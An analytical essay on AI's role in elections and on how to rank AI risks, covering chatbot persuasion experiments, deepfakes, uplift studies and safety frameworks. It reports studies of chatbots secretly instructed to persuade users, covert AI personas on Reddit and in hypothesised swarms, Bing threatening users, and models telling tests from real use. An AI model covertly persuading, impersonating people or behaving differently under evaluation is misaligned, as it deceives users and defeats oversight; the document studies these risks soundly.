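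The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. One set of clips showed Talarico reading old social media posts. PolitiFact found that the clips were fake but the posts were real. Such clips would be hard to classify in a list of false claims. Talarico responded with his own ads, including one with the line "Made by humans, not AI".

Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily elsewhere. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. The headline reasonably summarizes how the election went, but it goes too far as a claim about cause and effect.

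### Why the losses don't settle it

A party can lose an election even if its advertising helped, because it might otherwise have lost by more. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and in 2026 that party bought most of the AI ads. Measuring the ads' effect would require knowing what the result would have been in the same states with the same candidates and no AI.

The choice of targets makes this worse. Sponsors spend most against the opponents they fear, so the most deepfaked candidates will tend to be strong ones, and many will win whatever the ads do. Other advertising also makes the effect of AI ads hard to isolate. Between 12 and 25 October, pro-Republican sponsors bought about two-thirds of the $89 million of Senate advertising in Texas, and only part of that spending was on AI ads. Across all Senate races in the two weeks before that, Republicans had outspent Democrats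 by $267 million to $196 million, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Talarico could therefore have won whether the AI ads worked a little, did nothing, or backfired.

A proper test would randomly assign people to see an AI ad, a conventional ad making the same attack, or something unrelated. Comparing the first and third groups would show the effect of the ad, and comparing the first two would show the effect of using AI, which is what people are asking about. Political scientists have run 59 experiments of roughly this kind on ordinary campaign ads and found small effects.

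If an ad shifts half a percentage point of the vote, an experiment needs about 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect, though asking people's views beforehand reduces that number. Campaigns could run such experiments at lower cost by having streaming services show an ad to some households at random and withhold it from others, then surveying both groups. However, campaigns rarely publish such tests.

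Researchers also know little about how else campaigns used AI, since counts of ads don't capture other uses. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican strategists using it to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war and to scan social media for shifts in opinion. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) report on a meeting of specialists held days before the vote, where election officials' main concerns were inaccurate AI content and its effect on public trust. They leave open how effective the technology is and what it can properly be used for.

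Some of the news from that meeting was reassuring. Chatbots generally answered questions about when, where and how to vote accurately about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8 per cent would still be too high for a polling-place notice.

### What chatbots can do in an experiment

Ads and deepfakes are one-way messages. A chatbot can answer a voter's particular objections, and in experiments that makes a considerable difference.

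The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published that December. It reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 per cent, so an effect of ten points on a 100-point scale of agreement could become 15. Better instructions raised it by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, mattered less, as did the size of the model. About a third to two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

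The researchers checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The chatbots persuaded mainly by giving a lot of information, and when they were pushed to give more, they got more of it wrong.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of ordinary video ads in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland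 (2,118), voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by around ten points. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

These shifts are on a rating scale, and a person can warm to a candidate by four points without voting differently. The American result is probably the best guide to a presidential election, because most of those voters had known both candidates for years. The bigger shifts in Canada and Poland suggest that opinions move more easily where voters have fewer settled views.

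Comparisons between chatbots and ads also need care. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four chatbots with videos of human advocates. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the conversations could run for more than eight minutes. Part of a chatbot's advantage in such a comparison is that people spend longer with it.

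*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions, because people who move a slider on a survey may not do anything afterwards. The petitions covered subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Of the 14,779 British adults recruited, some talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that urged them to sign, and the rest talked with one about something neutral. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisers. The persuasive chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

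The chatbots that changed attitudes most did not produce the most petition signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Information changed opinions, mostly among people who had disagreed, while signatures came mostly from people who were already sympathetic and needed prompting. Campaigns call prompting supporters to act mobilisation, and many elections are won that way, so experiments that only measure opinions could miss an important use of AI. But signing a petition is easy, and it is not yet known whether a chatbot could get reluctant people to vote.

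AI persuasion can also reduce false belief. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of research.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen without that payment. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This showed that a company's chatbot could push a political line on millions of users, and a more careful company might do so unnoticed.

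The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and the other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of letting people get used to it, they randomly split 3,160 participants into three groups for eight weeks. For the first group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

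| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Words about basic income, per persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

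The hidden campaign's first problem was that only a third of the people in that group had heard anything about basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everybody's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered the message. They had chosen the subject because it is easy to raise in conversation. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion. A company that wanted to change minds about abortion would have had far fewer chances to bring it up.

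Failure to deliver the argument explains only part of the gap. Among people who received it, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. There was also no clear sign in the weekly surveys that the effect was building up. These results count against the argument that small effects accumulate, at least for passing remarks on a subject people don't care much about.

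The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect minutes afterwards, while some of the hidden messages were weeks old. If that effect had faded as fast as the effects in the *Science* experiments, roughly 0.14 standard deviations would have remained after a month, still about twice the effect on people the hidden campaign reached.

Users in the hidden group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more users, and outsiders could catch it by asking the chatbot the same questions every week.

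These results don't rule out that a better-designed attempt could be more persuasive. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, although training was the stronger method in the *Science* experiments. They also told it to be restrained, and the participants knew they were in a study. But the participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and few had firm opinions about basic income. These conditions are much more favourable to persuasion than those in most elections.

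### How both findings can be true

Allen, Watts and Rand estimated the impact of vaccine stories by multiplying persuasion by exposure, and the same calculation works for chatbots. Experiments with paid participants measure persuasion but fix exposure at 100 per cent.

Outside the laboratory, few people use chatbots for election information. According to a Pew survey that Bode and Groome cite, 8 per cent of American adults did so for the 2026 election. If chatbots had argued for the same candidate to all of them and shifted their votes by four points, the whole electorate would have shifted by about a third of a point. Four points is about the shift the pro-Harris chatbot produced on its rating scale.

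That is an upper estimate in most respects. People mostly ask chatbots factual questions, such as when the election is. In late September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude touched on elections and voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on how to vote. People who bring up politics also tend to be the most engaged, and their minds are the hardest to change. No company is known to have instructed its chatbot to back a candidate in 2026, and the effects of rival chatbots arguing for different sides would partly cancel out.

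But a third of a point can decide a close state, and the 8 per cent will probably grow. Velez and colleagues say that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a tight race. Their results are good evidence against the fear that chatbots are already remaking elections, but weaker evidence about elections in 2028 or 2032.

### The case that coordinated personas will change this

Some researchers think AI is about to solve the distribution problem. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues make this argument in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026). They describe one operator running thousands of AI personas, each with a name, a history and a memory of past conversations. The personas join real communities, vary what they write so they don't look like copies, and adjust their messages based on what works. A voter who would ignore a stranger's link might still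 be influenced by what looks like the opinion of a whole neighbourhood group.

This is a better argument than the one about a flood of deepfakes, because it concerns the second link of the chain. Paying people to maintain fake personas is expensive, but software can chat about football for a year before it mentions a candidate. The X experiment on feed algorithms also suggests that whom people follow has lasting effects. And people treat what others seem to believe as evidence, which is the mechanism Harris describes for inflated reports of false belief.

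One experiment provides evidence from outside the laboratory, though the researchers should not have run it the way they did. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. Some of the invented commenters claimed to be trauma counsellors or victims of abuse. A draft paper reported that the comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to be credited with changing somebody's view, and nobody in the forum appears to have exposed the accounts before the researchers did. After an outcry over the lack of consent, the researchers decided not to publish. The experiment shows that AI personas can pass for people over several months, but not that they can find an audience, since everybody in that forum had come to hear counterarguments.

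So far nobody has measured a swarm having an effect on an election. A new persona begins with no followers, and the Russian accounts of 2016 never appeared in the median Twitter user's timeline, even though people had run them for years. Platforms can also limit new accounts or require proof that a person is behind them, though several have cut back on such work. The claim would be considerably stronger if researchers found that coordinated AI accounts supplied even 1 or 2 per cent of the political posts that ordinary users see, but platforms currently give outsiders too little data to check.

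Campaigns may get around the limit more directly by phoning voters, since a caller doesn't have to wait for the voter to raise the subject. One Republican operative told Axios that AI agents would be calling voters to try to persuade them. But many people hang up, and a 2018 review by Kalla and David Broockman of 49 field experiments found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. An AI caller would have to do much better than human volunteers did, or be cheap enough to make small effects worth the money.

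### Where deepfakes have done harm

The best-documented harm from AI fakes has come mostly from fraud and from sexual images made without consent, rather than from elections. Neither needs a mass audience. A fraudster has to fool only one person, and a fake sexual image can humiliate its subject even when everybody who sees it knows it is fake. So the reasons for expecting little harm from election deepfakes don't apply to these uses.

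In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and the other colleagues were all deepfakes. Cases that size are rare. In the FBI's report on internet crime in 2025, complaints involving AI accounted for about $893 million of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses, or around 4 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because many victims can't tell whether the voice or photograph that fooled them came from AI. But some of the frauds that used AI would have succeeded without it.

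The numbers are larger for sexual images, and AI's role is clearer because most of the people who make them could not have done so before. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that people had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. The estimate comes from surveys of children, so it misses those who don't know this happened to them or won't say so. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of it in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

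Mainstream tools have contributed as well. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the new year of 2026, out of some 4.6 million images. It counted sexualised images whether or not the people in them had agreed, so the number made without consent is unknown. Even a small fraction of 3 million would be many times the combined number of election deepfakes that all the trackers found in 2024, although the trackers counted cases people had noticed and the campaign group estimated everything one tool had made.

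## Ranking AI risks when the evidence is incomplete

AI fakes had little visible effect on the 2024 elections but did a great deal of harm through fraud and sexual images, so "deepfakes" is too broad a category to rank as one risk. Most AI risks have the same problem. For each way a technology might do harm, a government has to estimate how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much of it a given measure would prevent. It rarely knows any of these well. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several methods for ranking risks despite this uncertainty, and fake news is a good test of them because many of the numbers missing in 2017 are now available.

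### When acting pays

Suppose a harm has probability p and would cost L, and a measure that costs C would prevent a share e of that loss. A government expects to lose pL if it does nothing, and C + p(1 − e)L if it acts. Acting is cheaper when C is less than peL, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(eL).

Take a measure that costs 5 and halves the harm, and compare a loss of 100 with a loss of 10,000.

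| | Loss of 100 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above which acting pays | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected saving if the probability is 30% | 15 | 1,500 |
| Expected saving if the probability is 5% | 2.5 | 250 |
| Cost of the measure | 5 | 5 |

If new research lowers the probability from 30 to 5 per cent, acting against the smaller loss is no longer justified. Acting against the larger loss would remain justified unless the probability fell below one in a thousand. A government with a limited budget can also rank measures by dividing each one's expected saving by its cost. At 5 per cent, the expected saving is half the cost of the measure for the smaller loss and 50 times the cost for the larger one.

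The debate after 2016 was mostly about the probability of harm (p) and its size (L), but some of the most damaging evidence concerned the share of harm a measure prevents (e). When researchers sharply cut what people saw from untrustworthy sources, they found no measurable change in beliefs. If a measure prevents 5 per cent of the harm instead of half, the probability needed to justify it against the smaller loss rises to 100 per cent, so it would break even only if the harm were certain. Governments also underestimated the downsides of acting (C), which should have included the jailing of journalists by some governments under the new laws.

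The formula lets anybody justify a failing case by increasing L. If L is 10 million, the threshold falls to one in a million. British MPs did something like this when they wrote that the fabric of democracy was at stake, because no evidence about exposure could outweigh a loss that large. A claim of enormous loss should therefore come with a threat model whose steps people can test.

### What changes when evidence is on its way

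The formula assumes that a government must either act now or never act, but often it can also wait for a study. Suppose the probability of harm is 15 per cent only because two situations are equally likely: in one the chance of harm is 30 per cent, and in the other it is zero. Suppose also that a year of research will show which is real.

With a loss of 100, acting now saves 7.5 on average and costs 5, a gain of 2.5. A government that waits a year gains 10 if the danger turns out to be real and spends nothing if it doesn't, an average gain of 5. Waiting is therefore twice as good if none of the harm happens during the year, and it remains better as long as less than a third of the preventable harm happens in that time. With a loss of 10,000, waiting is better only if less than one three-hundredth of the preventable harm happens during the year.

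Fake news seems to be a case where governments should have waited for better evidence, at least before passing laws that gave officials broad powers over speech. The first estimates from browsing records appeared in draft in 2018, little more than a year after the 2016 US election. The available evidence on exposure during that period suggests that waiting would have done little harm.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, because acting later can't undo it. But measures can be irreversible too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies. A developer that holds the weights back for six months of testing can still publish them afterwards, so uncertainty favours holding them back.

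A mistaken policy does less harm if the government can reverse it. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. The order reflected national security concerns about the models' hacking abilities, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, and the restrictions on Fable 5 had ended by late July. The order was a disruptive way to gain time, but the government could lift it.

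### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It is the right value for p when a measure applies only to the new technology. Kapoor and colleagues borrowed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk from computer security and applied it to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The same steps also work for fake news on Facebook in 2016.

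| Step | What the analyst has to do | Fake news in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Name the harm, who would cause it and how | Hoax sites and Russian agents sway voters with false or deceptive posts |
| Existing risk | Estimate the harm without the technology | Politicians and television already carried false claims to larger audiences |
| Existing defences | List what already limits the harm | Settled party loyalties, limited trust in unfamiliar sources |
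| Evidence of marginal risk | Show what the technology adds | Engagement counts, with no figures for exposure or persuasion |
| Ease of defending | Ask how defences could adapt | Facebook could demote stories, and later did |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | State what the conclusion depends on | People who met a story believed it and changed their votes |

Anyone who had filled in the second and fourth rows in early 2017 would have seen how weak the case was. Allcott and Gentzkow did much of this work that year by comparing fake stories with television advertisements, and their conclusion has held up fairly well.

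Kapoor and colleagues used the method to grade seven studies of how people might misuse open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study of disinformation described the threat but left out existing defences and gave no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. On its own, though, it can't show that open models make the world more dangerous.

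They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images made without consent to be considerable, because a model adapted to one person's face let people without any skill make images that had previously taken some practice with Photoshop. Later figures on child victims suggest they were right. They considered the marginal risk from software that finds security flaws low. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully for this, and defenders had the same tools.

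That second judgement soon needed rechecking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminals and state-linked attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations. It is still uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more, so the old conclusion may still hold. But Kapoor and colleagues had stated their assumption that the balance between the two would not shift dramatically as models improved, so a reader in 2026 can see which part needs checking. Few claims about fake news, whether alarming or reassuring, were written so that readers could check them this way.

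How dangerous a new model looks depends on what it is compared with. If each model helps a criminal 1.3 times as much as the one before, no single release looks alarming next to its predecessor, yet ten releases multiply the help nearly fourteenfold. In one part of its safety rules, OpenAI addresses this by comparing its models with the tools people had in 2021. Elsewhere in the same document, it allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and keeping safeguards stronger than the rival's, but the baseline can still shift with what rivals release.

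Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study tests one part of marginal risk directly by comparing how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI. The largest in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates, to carry out five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

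The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant. The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either, though 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and did so about six days sooner on average.

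This result is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial therefore makes a very large average effect unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

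Results from tests on a computer look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, often reaching the level of experts. Like engagement counts for fake news, these scores are quick to collect and measure an early step towards harm. Hong and colleagues found the obstacles at later steps. Both groups in their study rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to do the physical work.

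The result is weaker evidence about later models than about the ones people used in 2025. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Better models should make fewer such errors, though clumsy technique is harder for a chatbot to fix. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since newer tools and more practised users could do better. On the other hand, the trial spared participants some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

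Whether a modest effect matters depends on the size of the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious biological attack over some period is 0.5 per cent without AI, and that AI multiplies it by 1.4. AI then adds 0.2 percentage points, which is far below the 10 per cent threshold for a loss of 100 but twice the 0.1 per cent threshold for a loss of 10,000. A finding of "no significant difference" would not settle the argument about AI and biological attacks, although it would have come close to settling the one about fake news.

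The experiments on AI persuasion have the same problem in reverse. One open conversation with a chatbot changed the views of paid participants about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion did. An uplift study measures only the step toward harm that it tests, so researchers still have to find out how often that step occurs in practice.

### Capability thresholds and the removal of persuasion

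Companies have tried to avoid arguing about probabilities by setting thresholds in advance. Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that can do a specified dangerous thing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such promises remain voluntary.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help than 2021 tools did in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, where a model could, for example, help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

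The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; model autonomy; and persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion. It now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible in the same way with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating influence operations.

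OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion fails. Persuasion is measurable, since researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of people. It more likely fails on severity, because a stolen election would not count as severe harm unless it led to deaths or enormous financial losses. That definition largely determined the outcome, and evidence about persuasion could have changed the outcome only by showing that persuasion could cause such deaths or losses. Such deaths are conceivable, since if AI caused even 1 per cent of a death toll like the 232,000 that one estimate attributes to vaccine hesitancy, thousands would die. But a harm like that builds up over months, during which doctors and officials can respond, so the last criterion seems to exclude it.

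The critics had different complaints. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion from a core risk to a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was referring to tests of models that OpenAI or its customers have trained further. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted some of the changes but not the one to persuasion, and noted that OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from the list of subjects it meant to keep researching. He also objected to defending only against threats that somebody can lay out in detail.

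The decision to take persuasion off the list of catastrophic risks looks reasonable now. Since then, chatbots have shifted opinions in paid experiments but hardly at all in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues conclude that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. A threshold based on paid experiments would probably have triggered a warning about an effect that mostly disappears in ordinary use.

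Dropping it from the research list as well is harder to defend. Continuing to measure it costs a company like OpenAI little, so by the formula even a small probability of serious harm would justify the work. The evidence has moved in both directions since April 2025, and chatbots have proved able to get people to sign real petitions. The company that sells the chatbot is best placed to notice a change, because outsiders can't see most conversations.

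Thresholds make sense for harms that one capable user can cause, as with a weapon, but they are a poor guide to harms that require reaching millions of people, because those depend only partly on what the model can do. Thresholds also rely on accurate test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could allow a dangerous ability to go unnoticed. Even a written threshold can be ambiguous. AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was unclear what the "High" threshold for biology covered.

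### Monitoring, review dates and expiry

A government that can't determine a risk's probability in advance can adopt rules that help it find out sooner. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists 15 rules that would produce evidence about AI whatever the risk turns out to be. They include registering the most advanced models with a government body, reporting serious incidents promptly, monitoring how people use a model after release, and protecting whistleblowers. As of February 2025, only the EU, among the seven jurisdictions the paper compares, had enacted requirements for incident reporting and for monitoring after release.

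Only Facebook knew how small a share of Americans' News Feeds the Russian posts made up, and the public didn't learn it until a Senate hearing a year after the election. Requiring Facebook to report such figures regularly would have advanced the debate by months without giving anyone the power to remove posts.

But incident reports alone could repeat the mistake made with fake news. A list of 78 election deepfakes looks alarming or trivial depending on the total the reader imagines. Companies should report incidents with a denominator, such as the number of conversations or images in the same period. Incident reports work best for frequent harms like fraud, where a rising count gives people time to respond, and are little use against a disaster that happens once.

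A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, while a review date only requires them to look at the evidence. If the laws of 2017 to 2020 had contained sunset clauses, governments would have had to justify renewing them after the exposure research came out. That might not have stopped governments that wanted the powers for other reasons, but they would have had to say so publicly.

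If a measure works, little harm occurs, and legislators may take that as a reason to let it expire. This is the preparedness paradox again. Legislators can reduce this risk by planning a comparison before the law takes effect, for instance by introducing it in some regions first, and by writing down what result would justify dropping it. Where the possible loss is moderate, automatic expiry seems right after the experience with fake news, because it requires those who want to keep the law to make the case for it. Where the loss could be catastrophic, a review is safer, because the protection shouldn't lapse just because parliament was distracted.

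The review dates also need to be close together. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* to explain why they had issued an early update to a report less than a year old. OpenAI promises to review its list of tracked risks "periodically", without committing to a date.

### How much evidence should policy require?

Casper and colleagues wrote their list of rules as part of a dispute. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that the risks behind a highly committal policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They called for research on the marginal risk of AI for each kind of harm, and for a plan matching responses to conditions. In 2025 the same seventeen and three others published *Advancing science- and evidence-based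 AI policy* in *Science*.

The record on fake news is one of the better arguments for requiring evidence of harm before legislating. Dozens of governments passed laws against fake news without knowing how much of it their citizens saw. Some jailed journalists, and there is little sign that the laws changed what people believed. If governments had been required to show that people were seeing and believing fake news, many of these laws would have been narrower or never passed, at least where legislators were acting in good faith.

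In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. They want evidence on those limits as well as on the models. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, for instance, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They also want societies to work harder on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source.

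Resilience is a good choice when p is unknown because it often has benefits unrelated to AI. If a disease-monitoring system costs 5 and saves 4 by catching ordinary outbreaks, only the remaining cost of 1 has to be justified by its effect on AI risk. If the system would also halve an AI-related loss of 100, it is worth building when p is above 2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without those savings.

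Narayanan and Kapoor have also questioned whether anyone can put a meaningful probability on the most extreme AI risks, since there are no past data to calibrate it. This is a serious objection to estimating p and putting it into the formula, but the formula can still show how high p must be for a measure to be worthwhile. If a government works out that a measure is worthwhile when p is above 0.1 per cent, it can then ask whether anybody can confidently say the risk is lower.

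Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure and neglect those without precedent. Much of the research comes from firms that regulation would affect, and five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had industry ties that they didn't list. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

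Some of this applies to fake news, though the bias was not always in the direction Casper and colleagues have in mind. Platforms controlled the exposure data and researchers studied what was easy to count, but the resulting bias often made the danger look larger. Biased evidence is a reason to collect better evidence, but it doesn't show whether the true risk is larger or smaller than it appears.

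Their most useful contribution is to distinguish rules that limit what a developer may do with AI from rules about how it goes about it, such as documenting tests. They accept that limited understanding can be a fair reason to postpone the first kind, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with the second, because those rules produce the missing understanding. They answer the complaint that this would burden companies by saying that the biggest developers have already publicly promised even the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments.

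They slightly understate the downside of registration, describing it as some unnecessary paperwork. Reporting duties can also produce worthless reports, as X's doubtful figures under European law show. The Digital Services Act consists largely of process rules, and its critics still fear that companies will remove lawful posts to stay safe. But if the danger proves small, rules of this kind are much easier to accept than a law that lets a minister decide what is true.

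The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. The 2024 article also called for model registration, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of common ground among researchers from many countries, also calls on governments to set up reporting by the leading developers to generate evidence.

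There is still no agreement on what to do if the evidence comes too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. Their report doesn't recommend a policy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules once those laws have produced evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei also expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time to add binding rules.

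The formula is useful here because the probability it requires rises with the cost of the measure and falls with the size of the loss. A cheap measure against a possible catastrophe, such as a reporting rule, therefore needs very little evidence. A halt to AI development that cost 500 instead of 5, and halved a loss of 10,000, would be justified only if the probability of that loss were above 10 per cent, the same threshold as for the cheap measure against the small loss. People can reasonably disagree about whether the probability is that high, and more reporting or research may not settle the question in time.

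### Where fake news is a good guide and where it isn't

The comparison with fake news works best for the early steps in a threat model. In both cases, people took the ease of producing something dangerous as evidence that harm would follow, but there were obstacles at later steps. Forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory, much as commentators overestimated how many voters a hoax would sway. When a model passes a virology test, readers should ask what the test leaves out, just as readers of BuzzFeed's 2016 count should have asked how many people saw the stories.

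Measuring average effects works badly for risks in which a single event causes most of the loss. The harm from vaccine stories was the sum of millions of small effects, so an average over a large sample measured it well. An average over 153 novices reveals little about the most skilled or determined person among a million, who may be the only one who matters. OpenAI associates its "Critical" level in biology with millions of deaths.

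There are also few past cases to count. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent per flight. To show from experience alone that a yearly risk is below 0.1 per cent, a country would need about 3,000 years without the event. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is low, whereas a few months of browsing records were enough to show that most Americans rarely opened fake news sites.

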